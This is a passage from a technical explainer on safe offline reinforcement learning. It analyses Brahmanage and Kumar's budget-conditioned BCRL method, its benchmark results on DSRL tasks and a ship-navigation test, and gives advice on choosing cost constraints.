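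This rule can be too strict because it gives both outcomes the same surplus. Suppose the good state offers a valuable shortcut with a cost of 0.8, which is more than the available 0.44. Taking the shortcut there and the cheapest path from the bad state would have an expected cost of $1+0.9\cdot(0.8+8)/2=4.96$, which is below the original budget of 5. The best policy under that budget might take the shortcut, but the new rule forbids it. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their constraint can be stricter than the original one.

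The same idea sets the budget at the start of an episode. Each start gets its own unavoidable cost plus the same surplus:

$$\delta_0=V_c^*(s_0)+\kappa-\kappa_{\min}.$$

In the braking example with an overall budget of 0.15, a car at 20 meters gets a budget of $1+0.15-0.1=1.05$, while a car at 30 meters gets 0.05. A crash has a cost of 1, so the car at 30 meters is not allowed to crash. Without discounting, any overall budget from 0.1 to just under 1.1 now rules out avoidable crashes, so a rough guess at the budget is enough.

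The car at 20 meters has the opposite problem. Its budget covers the crash, so every action is allowed and it pursues reward. If braking reduces the reward, the car hits the wall at full speed. A feasibility-dependent objective that minimizes the worst violation would make the car brake, provided that $h$ reflects the force of the impact. Budget-Conditioned Reachability needs a cost that grows with severity to make the car brake, and even then the car brakes only as much as its budget requires.

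### From the theory to a trained policy

Brahmanage and Kumar's offline algorithm, BCRL, first learns $V_c^*$ and $Q_c^*$ from the dataset without using rewards. It then assigns each logged step a random budget between $Q_c^*(s,a)$ and the largest possible cost, so a logged action appears in training only with budgets large enough to cover it. A second pair of critics learns the reward from these steps, and the policy imitates the actions with the best returns, as in FISOR.

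With a budget of zero, the exact reward values no longer include reward that the agent can't safely collect, so the robot in the earlier example goes right. With a larger budget, it may go left. The designer can change the budget after training because the budget is an input to the policy.

The theorems don't cover the whole algorithm. At run time, no filter removes actions that exceed the budget. The policy should avoid them because it never saw them with that budget in training. BCRL also replaces both budget updates at run time with a rule for episodes of fixed length. If $C$ is the limit on total cost, the agent has spent $c_{\text{total}}$ so far, and $n$ steps remain, the rule sets

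$$\delta=\frac{C-c_{\text{total}}}{n}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first factor spreads the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps, and the second converts it into a discounted sum. With a limit of 20, 1,000 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the agent starts with $\delta\approx2$. If it has used 15 of the 20 by the halfway point, $\delta$ drops to about 1. This is a sensible way to ration a total budget, but the proofs cover other updates.

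### What BCRL achieved

Brahmanage and Kumar first compared the method with exact solutions in a small grid world, where moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. Both met the budget. The method earned slightly less than the optimum when movement was very random, and the gap closed as the randomness decreased.

They then tested BCRL on all 38 DSRL tasks, with three cost limits, three training runs and 20 episodes each. The table shows the average normalized return and cost for BCRL and three other methods that can adapt to different budgets. CAPS, the only new one, learns several policies and switches between them according to the remaining budget.

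| Family | BCRL | CAPS | CDT | LSPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, 21 tasks | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.34 / 1.10 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.60 / 1.01 |
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.38 / 0.54 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 1.24 |

BCRL passed all 38 tasks and CAPS passed 34. This weakens the argument from FISOR's cost-limit experiment, because a method with an explicit budget can evidently keep to it on a wide range of tasks. But the scores are averages over the three limits, so a policy could exceed the strictest limit and still pass. The strictest limits were 20 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10 for the other families, so the experiments don't test budgets close to zero, where errors in $V_c$ matter most.

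LSPC's high costs may partly be due to short training. When Brahmanage and Kumar trained it for a million steps and used the simulator to pick the best version, it had a lower cost than BCRL on all nine driving tasks and a higher return on seven. BCRL's driving scores in that comparison are identical to those in the main test, so they probably don't come from longer training.

BCRL also needed more tuning than FISOR. Brahmanage and Kumar used different expectiles for the three task families, and they changed the temperature and used the deterministic budget update only for the driving tasks. The cost expectile, which brings BCRL's estimate closer to the minimum when lowered, had a large effect on some tasks. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the normalized cost on BallRun from 0.07 to 3.09, while on DroneRun it lowered the cost from 0.54 to 0.11 and the return from 0.58 to 0.16. A method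 without a budget can thus be easier to set up, but the budget itself isn't the main reason BCRL needed more tuning.

An inaccurate cost critic can also let costs exceed the budget. When Brahmanage and Kumar stopped training the critic after 20 percent of the usual steps, the normalized cost rose from 0.50 to 2.79 on CarCircle1, well above the limit, but only from 0.39 to 0.60 on CarGoal1. They describe the effect on violations as minor, which fits only the CarGoal1 result.

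Their last experiment used a task that suits a budget. They trained policies on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, with a reward for reaching the destination and a cost of 1 whenever the ship came within 555 meters of another vessel. Coming this close is a sign of risk but doesn't mean a collision is imminent. In the busiest fifth of the scenarios, human captains were this close in 30 percent of the time steps. A rule against ever coming this close would probably leave few feasible states.

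BCRL's ship came this close in 26 percent of the steps and reached its destination in 88 percent of the episodes. With CAPS, the ship came this close in 23 percent of the steps but reached its destination in only 73 percent of the episodes. With another method, CCAC, it came this close in 11 percent of the steps but never reached its destination. The drop from 30 to 26 percent is modest, and the experiment doesn't measure actual collisions, for which a zero-violation constraint would still make sense.

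### Several limits at once

Brahmanage and Kumar extend their method to several costs by giving each its own budget and allowing only actions that fit all of them. Their example is a robot that has to avoid collisions and preserve its battery. But checking each budget separately isn't enough. Suppose the robot has 5 units of charge and a collision budget of zero. The short way home uses 4 units but leads through a hazard, while the long way is safe but uses 8. The state passes both checks because each limit can be met by one of the routes, even though no action satisfies both limits. As with reaching a target while avoiding hazards, the agent needs a joint value that measures whether one policy can meet both requirements.

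### Choosing a formulation

The choice should depend on what a single violation means:

- If it is a serious harm that nobody would trade for reward, such as a collision, use a zero-violation constraint in feasible states and a separate objective in infeasible ones.
- If only the total matters and each trip has its own limit, put the remaining amount into the state. Battery charge is the typical case.
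- If only the average over many trips matters, as with fuel costs or wear, use a budget on expected cost. Budget-Conditioned Reachability is a good option if the limit may change after training.
- If every state carries some risk of serious harm, set an explicit limit on the probability of a violation. Otherwise the scale of $h$ or the cap on the multiplier will set one implicitly.

A delivery drone needs both a strict rule against collisions and a limit on battery use. Its designer should include the remaining charge in the state and learn one safety value for both constraints, so that the drone doesn't take a collision-free route that it lacks the charge to finish.
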